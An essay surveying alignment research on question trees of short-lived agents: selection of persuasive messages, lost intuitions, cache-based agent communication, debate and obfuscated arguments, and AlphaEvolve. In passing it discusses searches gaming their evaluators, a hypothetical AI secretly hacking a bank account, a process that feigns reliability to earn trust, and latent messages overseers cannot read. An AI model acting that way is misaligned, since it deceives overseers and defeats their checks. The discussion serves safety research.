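Wentworth's remaining objection applies even if every agent is honest and tries hard. It draws on the essay *Unconscious Economics*, which distinguishes three ways incentives change behaviour. People may respond to them deliberately, rewards may reinforce habits without anyone noticing, or the incentives may select who and what survives. For example, if a website pays video makers by the view, those who happen to like lurid titles will earn enough to continue, and the site will fill with lurid titles even though nobody chose them for the money.

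Wentworth imagines an agent far down a question tree who ignores her sub-question and instead reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and argues why. The agent above her finds the argument compelling and passes it on, and so does the next. Most such messages will not get far. But a very large tree produces many of them, and those that reach the top will be the ones that agents find hardest to resist passing on, whether or not they are true.

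Christiano's tree of ten levels, in which every agent asks ten questions, has a billion agents on its lowest level. If one in a million of them sends up a message like this, there are a thousand such messages, and each must be passed on by eight agents to reach the top. Suppose 999 of them are easy to dismiss, and each agent passes them on only one time in ten. The chance that any of these reaches the top is about one in 100,000. If the remaining message persuades nine agents out of ten, it has a 43% chance of reaching the top. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how passing messages up a tree can select a highly persuasive one, even if no agent set out to write it.

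Selection among messages does no harm when agents can check what they receive, because true answers are then passed on further than false ones. It is dangerous when an argument is easier to believe than to test. The tree of agents may then give wrong answers, which is a capability failure. There may also be an alignment failure, because the message that gets through can change what the person at the top tries to do.

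One commenter proposed giving the agents a laboratory so they could test many of their answers by experiment. Wentworth said this would make him a lot more optimistic. Another suggested that 90% or even 99% of the agents could work on checking, incentives and training instead of the original question. Wentworth thought designing all this would be about as hard as the alignment problem itself, and the tree of agents would have to do it. Low-bandwidth oversight would also help, since a two-word message has little room for a persuasive argument, but it would restrict useful arguments just as much.

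Copies of a careful person might be on their guard. Wentworth expected that copies of himself would be, though he wasn't confident, and he noted that most people probably believe the same of themselves and are probably wrong. Shah agreed that selection could become a major problem for these schemes, but thought there was little real-world evidence that it alone is enough to make teams not worthwhile. But no human organisation has a billion members answering one question, so existing teams provide little evidence about selection on that scale.

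## Skills and intuitions that a long reasoner retains

Yudkowsky's agents run out of time because mathematics takes longer than a day to learn, even from a good textbook. A long reasoner also gains abilities that no textbook contains. Someone who has translated novels for twenty years can tell that a sentence sounds wrong before she can say why, and a colleague can't get this ability from her notes. A *retained intuition* is a skill or sense of what will work that an agent gained through practice and cannot fully put into words. If hard questions depend on retained intuitions, short-lived agents may fail at them even when every message in the tree is clear and honest.

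### What practice leaves behind

Harth argued in *Intuition*, an earlier post in his series, that people use the word "intuition" for results they can't explain afterwards, not for a separate way of thinking. They catch a ball without being aware of any calculation, and 40 comes to mind when they read 8 × 5, but they don't call either of these intuition. A mathematician who feels that a conjecture is true may attribute this to intuition, but will stop once she has a proof, even though the proof isn't what first convinced her.

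In all these cases, Harth says, people are aware of the result but not of the process that produced it. He calls such a process a *primitive*, a term he took from the writer TurnTrout. Primitives differ from person to person. A computer scientist sees 2¹⁰ and thinks of 1,024, while most people have to work it out by repeated doubling. A professional chess player immediately senses how promising a position is.

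A question tree can split a task into primitives but no further. The agents must manage with the primitives they have or acquire new ones, which Harth thinks usually takes talent and a great many examples. He mentions the popular claim that mastering a field takes 10,000 hours, though he says it is probably not literally true. If 40,000 agents worked for fifteen minutes each, they would work 10,000 hours in total, but the last would be no more practised than the first. The designers could start with an expert to give every agent a good set of primitives, but Harth expects that the set would hardly grow after that.

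Language models pick up something similar within a single task. As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token in a *key-value cache*, a short-term memory that it uses to process later tokens. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) gave a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model answered 62.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples and 63.4% when it still had access to them. Most of the benefit remained because reading the examples had changed how the model represented the question.

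### Skills that small questions cannot reach

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai raises a difficulty that applies even if every agent is already an expert. He suggests that a translator's skill may sit in connections in her brain that she can't inspect. She can use it only by reading the kind of material she practised on, which is whole sentences in context. If a tree splits each sentence into smaller pieces, no agent sees such material, so the tree loses part of a skill that all its agents have.

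A translator who reads the whole sentence "They ate their lunch on the bank" thinks of a river at once. An agent who receives only "the bank" could ask another agent whether the text mentions water, but only if she notices that the word is ambiguous. Dai points out that people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice ambiguity. He therefore expects the agents in the tree to read things too literally without realising it.

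Christiano credited Dai with the argument and gave an exact version of it. Suppose Christiano's brain contains a function *f* that randomly assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. He can give a string's value after listening to it at one bit per second, and there is no other way to find the value. If each agent is a copy of him that can listen for only N seconds, the tree can learn the value of every string of up to N bits. It can only guess the value of a string of N + 1 bits, because the values of shorter strings give no information about it, so it will be right half the time however many agents it has. A single copy of Christiano that could listen for one more second would be able to give the correct value.

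This is consistent with Ought's argument that a tree can carry out any computation. The tree can follow any written method, but nobody has written down *f*.

Christiano thought how much the loss matters depends on what *f* contains, and that losing meaningless bits does no harm. He thought a system could do without detailed knowledge of human values for a while, provided it understood that people want to avoid disasters and stay in control. Losing a skill such as accurate prediction would be worst, because the system might lose out to a competitor that has it.

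Dai's argument is strongest against low-bandwidth oversight, where the sub-questions are small. An agent who has a day and a whole chapter can use everything she knows about translation. The argument still applies, though, when a task is too big for any agent's context. For example, an editor's sense that a novel drags in the middle helps little if each agent reads only one chapter.

Dai worried most about the skill of splitting questions. To break a request into parts, an agent has to understand what the user means, what he would object to, and how to keep him in control. Much of this is as hard to put into words as the skill of translating. When a request is so large that even the work of splitting it must be divided among agents, this skill may be lost too. Dai imagined asking an AI system to make some money and having it secretly hack into his bank because it didn't know he would think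 this wrong. Christiano answered that this would be incompetence rather than an attempt to escape correction, and that a competent system could probably avoid it. His answer seems right for a case as obvious as hacking a bank, but less so for a request that is difficult because of what the user left unsaid.

### Dropping a skill and learning it again

Christiano proposed to keep splitting tasks and accept the loss of some skills. This leaves an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. The tree would then have to recover the missing skills from outside sources, such as human translators. It could begin with less than its agents know, but Christiano needed it to become good at learning from whatever data it received. He would test the approach by asking whether the agents could still reach any level of ability if they had never trained at the task.

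There is a good argument that many agents can match one long reasoner on skills that people can formalise. A mathematician with a feel for calculus quickly reaches conclusions that would take longer to derive from the formal rules. But the rules are easy to distribute among agents, and a tree of agents can do a lot of slow work, so it loses only speed.

Vision is a harder case, because people recognise a cat without knowing any rules for it. Christiano tested this with a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One claims that it is a cat because the ears are pointed, supports this by claiming that two lines meet at about 60 degrees, and continues with more and more detailed claims. If the disagreement comes down to a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily and that a tree could classify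 images by following such claims in reverse. Three rounds is very little evidence, however. The honest debater could also see the cat already and so knew which claims to make, whereas a tree that starts from the pixels would have to find them.

Relearning a skill from nothing can be quick. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017), the program AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of Go strategy and within three days invented advanced strategies that human players had never discovered. But a Go program can play against itself as often as its designers like, with a clear result after every game, and translation doesn't allow that kind of practice. AlphaGo Zero also kept what it had learned throughout the three days. If its designors had replaced it every fifteen minutes with an untrained program that could read its predecessor's notes,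 each of the 288 programs would have started as a beginner.

Agents who don't live long enough to practise therefore need an external store for the skills and intuitions that people develop through practice. They could train a neural network by hand, with each agent doing a little of the arithmetic, but they would again be running a program that none of them understood. Dai asked what advantage this would have over ordinary machine learning if the agents contributed only the ability to follow literal instructions.

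Learning from outside experts also brings back the risk of corruption that small questions were supposed to remove. If the tree consults a human translator in large chunks, something in the material might corrupt her, and the tree would learn from her corrupted answers. But it won't get all the information it needs if it consults her in small chunks. Dai saw no clear way to learn these skills safely.

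### Keeping the skill in a trained model

Distillation is one way to store skills, as Christiano illustrates by comparison with Go in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017). AlphaGo Zero learns to predict, for any board position, which move it will finally choose and who will win. It uses both predictions to guide 1,600 steps of search before each move, and the network is then trained on what the search finds.

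In amplification, the tree takes the place of the search. No agent practises for more than a few minutes, but the system as a whole can practise because the model keeps what it learned in earlier rounds. Harth's account omits this because he applied it to HCH, where the human at every point in the tree stays the same.

Distillation can turn the tree's slow, explicit work into quick judgment, as practice does for a person. But the model can acquire only the skill that the tree's answers display, so a tree that translates too literally will train a model that does the same.

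Vaniver also pointed out that AlphaGo's network changes only between games, while a better player might refine its intuition during the game too. For example, a surprise in one corner of the board might make a player see the rest of the board differently. Agents exploring separate continuations can't share this insight unless information also passes between their branches. Christiano replied that an agent can get the same effect by rerunning the other branch as part of its own work. He didn't mind the inefficiency, because training never runs more than a few of the tree's agents at a time.

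If each branch depends on what all the earlier ones discovered and has to rerun them from the beginning, the work doubles with each branch. The second branch takes two runs, the third takes four, and the twentieth takes 2¹⁹, or 524,288. A higher-level agent can avoid this by adding the lessons of each finished branch to the next question. But those lessons have to fit into a message, and a changed intuition about the whole board may not fit.

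### Keeping the knowledge in a text

Christiano later proposed a store that people could read, and called the idea "learning the prior". He started with a person who has to make forecasts after reading a few pages of background. He noted that her forecasts would be worse than those of someone who had practised on the data for years. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained it with an example about dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*.

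Some workers have to label photographs by breed, but they don't know the breeds. They have a labelled collection in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and an unlabelled collection in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary image classifier might learn that a white lower half means "husky", and would then fail on grass. Barnes instead searches for the text *z* that gives the highest value of

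log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

P(*z*) is how plausible people find the text in itself. The sum runs over the labelled photographs, and P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that people would give to the correct breed *y* for photograph *x* if they believed the text. Asking people for all these judgments would take too long, so trained models predict them. A text that describes huskies as large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves does as well on the sum as one about white pixels, but people find the first far more plausible. It therefore scores higher overall, and the workers use it to label the huskies on grass.

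The method suits short-lived agents because nobody has to study the whole collection. Each person compares one photograph with the text, which holds lessons from all the photographs. For harder subjects, Christiano imagined a text perhaps trillions of words long. No person could read it all, so a model would produce whichever part someone wanted, and amplification would help people use it.

Barnes saw that such a text would leave things out. Explaining how to recognise a dog breed is probably much harder than teaching someone with examples, and unconscious pattern recognition may do better than any list of features. Diagrams might help with dogs, but it is much less clear what would help people follow instructions about how proteins fold. The best text is also hard to find, because no gradient shows which change of wording would improve it.

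Barnes's alternative is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A blind person could label photographs by running this network and reading the notes, but with a text they would have to go through each image pixel by pixel. The notes might be wrong, since a snow detector labelled as a husky detector would do equally well on the training photographs. Barnes hoped that people would notice if the network wasn't using ears and tails. She left open whether notes could give a person access to everything a network has learned, and described the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The skill would also be in the network's weights again, so people could rely on it only as far as they could check the notes.

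Written lessons are a simpler form of storage. After finishing a task, an agent writes down what it learned, and later agents receive the collected notes along with their own tasks. This takes little effort, anyone can read the notes, and the next agent on the same project can use them immediately, which distillation doesn't allow. A programming agent might record that the tests fail unless the database is started first. It is much less likely to record what lets an experienced programmer guess which of forty files contains a bug. Barnes's scheme scores each text on the whole labelled collection. Nothing similar tests a lesson that an agent writes after one task, so an agent that succeeded by luck may pass on the wrong explanation.

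### Passing working state without words

Language models can also pass each other their internal numbers instead of text. In LatentMAS, the system introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), agents running the same model with different instructions hand over their key-value caches. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. In the other, specialists in code, mathematics and science work separately and another agent combines their results. At each step, an agent feeds its latest internal numbers back in as its next input, without choosing a word, for up to 80 steps, and only the last agent writes text.

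The researchers compared this with the same teams exchanging text and with a single model working alone, on nine benchmarks and using models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On average, LatentMAS improved accuracy over the text teams by 2.8% when the agents worked in turn and by 4.6% with specialists. It improved accuracy over the single model by 14.6% and 13.3%, respectively.

The differences look smaller in percentage points. On the six more general benchmarks, with three sizes of the Qwen3 model and the agents working in turn, LatentMAS beat the text teams by an average of 1.4 points. The text teams beat the single model by 7.1 points, so they had about five-sixths of LatentMAS's advantage over it. In four of the eighteen comparisons, the text team did better than LatentMAS. On the harder AIME mathematics contests, the two kinds of team never differed by more than one problem out of thirty.

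This loss is small, considering how much more information the internal numbers can hold than text. Zou and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, one step of the 14-billion-parameter model can express as much information as about 471 tokens of text. Either most of the extra information was useless for these tasks, or the next agent could reconstruct it from the text because it was running the same model.

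LatentMAS changes how the agents think as well as how they communicate, so the comparison doesn't isolate what agents lose by communicating in words. Also, an agent that inherits the whole cache has everything that was in its predecessor's context, which makes it more like a long reasoner with new instructions than a short-lived agent.

Fu and colleagues compared cache transfer between different models with passing text. In cache transfer, a helper model and an answering model both read the question, and a small extra network converts the helper's cache into a form the answering model can use and adds it to that model's own cache. In the text version, the helper writes a short analysis for the answering model to read. The answering model in the main tests was Qwen3-0.6B, which alone averaged 37% on four multiple-choice benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the helper, text raised the average by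 5.6 points and cache transfer raised it by 11.0. With two other helpers, the gain from text was 57% and 74% of the gain from cache transfer.

These figures probably exaggerate how much is lost by communicating in text. The researchers trained the converting network on 500,000 examples, while the text version had no such training. When they used Qwen3-0.6B as its own helper, cache transfer still averaged 46.4%, compared with 48.0% with the other model's help and 42.6% with text. Much of the advantage over text therefore remained even without another model's understanding to convey. In a separate test on long documents, the advantage over text grew from 3.9 points for the shortest to 5.1 for the longest. This is consistent with text losing more when there is more to convey, but the increase is modest.

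*Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes CacheFuse, a newer method that doesn't need a trained converter. It takes a weighted average of the caches of two Qwen3 models of different sizes. The receiving model improved whether the help came from a larger or a smaller model, and the combination could outperform both. The receiving model also began its answer much sooner than when the help came as text. However, the two caches must have the same dimensions, and the experiments used only models that divide text into tokens the same way.

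All these experiments test what a language model works out while handling one question, and none of the models learned anything lasting from its tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence about skills that take years to acquire. Copies of one model also share all the skills in their weights, so they don't need to pass these on in messages. To measure the loss of retained intuition, researchers could train one copy on a long series of related problems, have it write the best notes it can, and test how well a copy without that training does with those notes.

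Cache transfer also gives up a safeguard, because people can read the messages in a question tree but not a cache. Christiano guessed that a set of 10³⁰ possible inputs was too large to be safe. One step of Qwen3-0.6B produces 1,024 numbers, and even if each could only be 0 or 1, there would be about 10³⁰⁸ possibilities. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that turns the agents' internal steps into readable text, but that text may also omit whatever is hard to put into words.

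## Whether search and checking can replace insight

A question tree may not need an expert's unspoken skill if it can reach the expert's answers in another way. Alex Zhu's short post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* considers a hard test of this. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them new. He credited them to his family goddess and described visions of scrolls of mathematics unfolding before him. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of his claims.

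Zhu quotes a story about Ramanujan and a puzzle. A street has n houses, numbered in order from 1, where n is from 50 to 500. The house numbers below x add up to the same total as those above x. The task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved every puzzle of this kind. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then "the answer came to my mind".

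A tree of agents could easily solve the puzzle as posed. The condition amounts to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so 451 agents could each take one value of n and test whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square. The agent with n = 288 would find 41,616, which is 204², but none of the agents would learn anything about longer streets. The continued fraction for √2, 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), also gives solutions for longer streets. Cutting it off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Halving 577 − 1 and 408 gives 288 and 204, and every second fraction after that gives another street. To find this method by search, the agents would have to test methods instead of numbers, and there are far more methods to test.

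Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results. But he doubts that it could have produced them, because he knows of no later mathematician who reasoned as Ramanujan did.

### Knowing at least as much as the system under review

Zhu's doubt matters for oversight because an AI system might reason as Ramanujan did, and its overseers would need to know whatever it knows. Christiano tried to define this requirement in *Towards formalizing universality*. He compares a question-answering system A, such as a tree, with some computation C. He takes A's beliefs to be the answers it gives, and C's beliefs to be anything an observer could reasonably infer from its behaviour. For instance, a chess program's moves may suggest that it values a pawn at three turns.

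A question-answering system A *epistemically dominates* a computation C if someone who knew the beliefs of both would always go by A's. Suppose A puts the chance that a bridge will collapse at 10% and C puts it at 60%. If A dominates C, a person who hears both figures should put the chance at 10%, because A has already taken account of whatever led C to 60%. A method of building question-answering systems is *ascription universal* if, for any computation, it can produce a system that dominates it. For example, if C designs a computer with a backdoor that would work, the system built to oversee C has to know about the backdoor.

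Christiano wants the overseer to be at most modestly bigger than C. He hopes that, for some fixed number k, a tree with budget kN can dominate anything a tree with budget N could simulate.

Wei Dai questioned that fixed number. He guessed that the tree would have to take the Ramanujan-like system apart, work out why its methods succeed, and then reproduce them. He thought this was possible but might take a lot of computation. The tree might first need a good theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, which is an open research problem. If the work needed to understand the system grew with the square of the system's effort, overseeing a million steps of reasoning would take a trillion steps, compared with ten million if k = 10.

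Christiano answered that a tree may trust an intuition because it has worked. If a process has produced a thousand theorems that all turned out to have proofs, "this process outputs true statements" is a simpler explanation than "this process outputs true statements whenever someone can check". The tree can therefore extend some trust to the next claim without knowing how the process arrived at it. He recognized that this fails if the process has aims of its own and outputs true statements in order to be trusted later. Its record would look the same, so the tree would have to understand how the process works internally. Dai took this to mean that an overseer needs to understand a system only well enough to rule out malign reasoning, which might be much easier than understanding all of it.

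### A billion proposals and one checker

Christiano proposed that a tree of agents with no Ramanujan to trust could imitate insight by brute force. Many agents each propose a solution, perhaps the first that comes to mind, and the tree checks the proposals without needing to know where they came from.

When right answers are rare, the checker must almost never accept a wrong one. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has one chance in 2³⁰ (about a billion) of proposing the right answer, and 2³⁰ agents try. On average, one of them gets it right. If the checker wrongly accepts one bad proposal in a million, about 1,070 wrong proposals pass for each right one, and a random pick from the accepted proposals would be right less than 0.1% of the time. For that pick to be right even half the time, the checker could wrongly accept only about one bad proposal in a billion.

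Checking twice would solve this if the two checks made independent mistakes. Only one bad proposal in a trillion would pass both, so the chance that any of the billion did would be about one in a thousand. But if the checkers are copies of one person, they miss the same errors. If ten of the billion proposals contain an error that she always misses, all ten will pass, however many copies of her check them. A large search will produce such proposals by accident and tend to select them, just as a large tree tends to pass its most persuasive messages upward.

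Christiano warned that a powerful search might turn up an attack on the checking process itself. He hoped the checking could be much larger than the search, with many agents examining each proposal. That would give the agents more chances to notice an error, provided they can still recognise it when the checking is divided among them.

Vaniver also objected that the agents need some way to spread out over the possible solutions, or they may examine the same ones repeatedly and never reach the rest. This is hard when solutions involve continuous quantities and there is no obvious list to divide among the agents. Relying on brute force also seemed to him like giving up on competing with faster methods. He added that a more selective search could avoid dangerous proposals from the start, whereas brute force depends entirely on the checker for safety.

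Christiano replied that the agents could pick proposals at random. In the example above, they would need about 4.9 billion random proposals for a 99% chance that at least one was right, which is not a prohibitive increase. He was also not worried about the computation required, which distillation is supposed to limit. He agreed that search turns the problem of finding a good solution into the problem of securely recognising one.

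Picking at random answers Vaniver's point about coverage only if the agents are capable of proposing the right idea. A billion agents who have never heard of continued fractions may have no realistic chance of proposing one. The number of tries also rises steeply when a solution needs several ideas. If a solution needs two ideas, each a one-in-a-billion guess, the agents need about a billion billion tries when they can check only the finished solution. They need only about two billion if they can recognise the first idea as progress before they look for the second. Search is therefore much better at replacing insight on problems where a checker can recognise a useful partial solution.

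### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

The work of checking a formal proof can be split perfectly, because every line follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. A thousand agents can check a thousand lines without understanding the theorem. Ordinary reasoning has to be expanded a great deal before anyone can check it this way. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an AI system's short computation may have a human-checkable version too long for the system to write out. The overseers would then have to check some parts and infer that the rest is sound.

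In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this in *Debate update*. They had been testing debate, which Christiano had earlier tried with images, as a way for a human to judge between two AI systems. People played the debaters and argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew to be wrong, although neither could say where the error was. They called such arguments *obfuscated*.

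Their simplest example is the number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its prime factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime and supports this with two claims: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none between X and RSA-2048 itself. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but she can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Her opponent can keep dividing the range, and almost every small range the judge examines will contain no factor.

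In that case the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and testing for primes is easy, so Barnes and Christiano didn't think the example would defeat debate. They also gave a general method for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side knows to be true or false, then asserts both A and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it cannot imply F, which is false, and if A is false, her first assertion is wrong. With slightly more elaborate statements, she can split each assertion again and still have only one false claim among the results. After twenty rounds there are 1,048,576 claims. A judge who checks a thousand of them at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding the false one.

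Honest arguments don't look very different from dishonest ones. Those for the physics problems were also long, with around thirty claims before the halfway point, and a mistake in any of many places could have invalidated them. The honest debater may know that her opponent's approach is wrong because it feels messy to her after solving many similar problems, but she can't easily prove that intuition to a judge.

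Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. But they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, so it is unclear how many of the errors a competent physicist who had not seen them before would have found.

The problem also arises in question trees, even without a dishonest debater. An agent may split a question into sub-questions that the model answering them doesn't know how to answer. Barnes pointed out that overseers can't always tell the resulting tree from a sound one without unpacking all of it. This is a problem for Christiano's search, because an argument with one error among a million steps will pass almost any spot check, and a search through a billion proposals will keep the arguments that pass. Checking every step would avoid this, but only if the argument is small enough.

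### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to find the error. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low and says which. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge directly. The prover earns a reward only if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error.

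Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random, that subclaim will probably be true, and the estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. The prover gains little, because it can't show where the estimator is badly wrong. In an ordinary debate, the estimator would have to guess which subclaim was false, and would usually lose.

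The main theorem has two parts. First, if an honest prover knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is *stable*, it can secure a minimum reward against any estimator, however powerful. Second, for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average gain from lying small across the questions, even when the argument is unstable and obfuscated.

Stability limits how much an argument can depend on any few of its parts. In a ρ-stable argument, if each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 essential steps, a 1% chance of error in each could add up to certain failure, so ρ is 100. If a true claim can only be split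 in an unstable way, the protocol rejects it, which errs on the side of safety but loses the overseers a correct answer. This matters for Ramanujan-like results, because mathematical proofs are the paper's example of arguments that depend very precisely on each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to a formal proof checker and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

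The computation the estimator needs also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof builds the estimator by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. It shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the researchers found and corrected.

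Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post announcing the protocol, she said that it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten schemes that split up questions. Overseers could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she had described in 2020 was how to accept honest arguments that look the same, and she didn't think the protocol solved it in her original examples. She suggested that the honest debaters in those experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments more stable. The first attempt to train language models under the protocol, on long multiple-choice reading questions, failed. The researchers who ran it blamed a mismatch between the theorem's assumptions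 and the way such models learn, not just a lack of scale.

### New mathematics from an automatic checker

Search has worked well where a computer program can do the checking. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a collection of programs that attempt a problem. It gives some of the better ones to a language model, which writes variations on them. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program, and the best go into the next round. Each call to the model resembles a short-lived agent, since the model keeps nothing from one call to the next and the progress is stored in the programs.

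In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. One improvement concerned Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. Mathematicians want these sets to be as small as possible. The problem was set in a space whose coordinates are whole numbers that wrap around at a prime p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points in the space. The gain was slight, because the best earlier bound had the same first two terms and was only less precise about the rest.

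AlphaEvolve's evaluator had scored the construction only on particular primes. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof that the formula held in general, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify line by line. This is close to what Christiano hoped for, with many proposals followed by a check that splits into tiny steps. The formal check didn't extend to four dimensions, where the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the proof themselves.

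The results depended heavily on the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited gaps in the scoring instead of solving the problem. For instance, if an evaluator meant to confirm that a function is never negative tests it only at selected points, the search can find a function that dips below zero between them. The researchers also found that a score that rises gradually could work better than one that counts only complete successes, which fits the arithmetic of finding one idea at a time. The system sometimes struggled when no smooth score was available.

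More proposals could make up for a weaker proposer, but only to a point. On one of the easier problems, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, yet it beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. AlphaEvolve at first found only two-dimensional Nikodym sets that left out on the order of q log q of the q² points. When the mathematicians told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, it immediately did much better and eventually found several such sets. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. They were judging one system in 2025, and search could achieve more with a stronger proposer.

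Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, since most problems already came with a quantity to maximise or minimise. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions, because many requirements became clear only once they saw early results. Anyone who wanted to use search to produce a good contract, or a safe plan for an AI system, would also have to discover such requirements, and would have no equivalent of Lean to check that the list was complete.

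## What is lost when context passes through messages

AlphaEvolve can start each call with no memory of earlier ones because the programs it stores contain all the progress the next call needs. Few kinds of work leave such a complete record. A detective halfway through a case knows what the witnesses said, which leads she dropped and why, and which of her conclusions would fall if one alibi proved false. *Wide state* is working knowledge like this, too large or too interconnected to fit into a short message without loss.

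Vaniver raised this problem in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2018 post *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Someone searching for the best solution to a numerical problem keeps in mind where she is, where she has already been, and her earlier judgments about where to go next. Sometimes this information compresses well. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of requirements, keeps its whole state in one table of numbers, so an agent can update the table once, pass it on and disappear. Vaniver expected creative science and engineering to be different. He imagined a scientist who spends a week digesting everything that has happened so far but vanishes before she can move the work forward, so her replacement has to spend another week digesting it.

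### A week each or ten minutes each

Another commenter under the same post asked how a tree could work out how to upload a human brain to a computer and run it 10,000 times faster. The commenter thought this would take at least a year of a competent scientist's reasoning, however people split it up. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week, one after another, could fail to match one scientist thinking for a year. He could imagine them failing on problems that need unusual creativity or concepts that people have to handle intuitively. But brain uploading seemed to him to split well enough, because different people can consider different approaches, each approach has separate steps and constraints to check, and each hypothesis has to fit many separate observations.

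The commenter agreed, and thought it plausible that large teams of scientists who each lived for a week could replicate any human intellectual progress, but doubted that ten million scientists living ten minutes each could match a single scientist with a week, even though together they would have about 10,000 times as long. In a week, a scientist might spend a day or two learning what others had worked out and still have time to add to it. Ten minutes would be too short for that, so the scientists would have to act as the transistors of a machine that none of them understood.

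### The alchemists' ceiling

The commenter explained this intuition with *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), a short story on the blog Slate Star Codex. In it, an alchemist tells a king's messenger why his guild can't spare anyone to save a dying prince. He asks the messenger to imagine an art that a student can learn in a tenth of the time the masters took to discover it. Nobody can add to the art before mastering all of it, nobody can specialise, and everybody dies after 70 years of work.

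The first master discovers 70 years' worth of work and writes it down. The second spends 7 years reading and 63 on research, and leaves 133 years' worth. The third reads for 13.3 years and leaves 189.7 (the story gives 200, apparently through a subtraction error). After n generations the total is 700 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) years. It never reaches 700, because learning 700 years of work would take a whole life. The fiftieth master has less than five months left for research, and the hundredth has less than a day. An editor who rewrites the books so that students learn twice as fast can raise the limit to 1,400 years, but editors also have limited lifespans and can improve only what they have had time to understand.

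The same arithmetic applies to short-lived agents. Suppose each agent has *L* minutes. It needs *c* minutes to understand the question, plus *a* minutes for each minute of progress already made. Once the group has made *W* minutes of progress, the next agent spends *c* + *aW* minutes catching up. The agent can add something only if this is less than *L*, so the group's progress can't exceed (*L* − *c*)/*a*.

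If L = 10, c = 2 and *a* = 0.1, the first agent adds 8 minutes of progress, the second adds 7.2 and the tenth adds about 3.1. As more agents join, the total approaches but never exceeds 80 minutes. If the notes take half as long to absorb (*a* = 0.05), the limit rises to 160 minutes.

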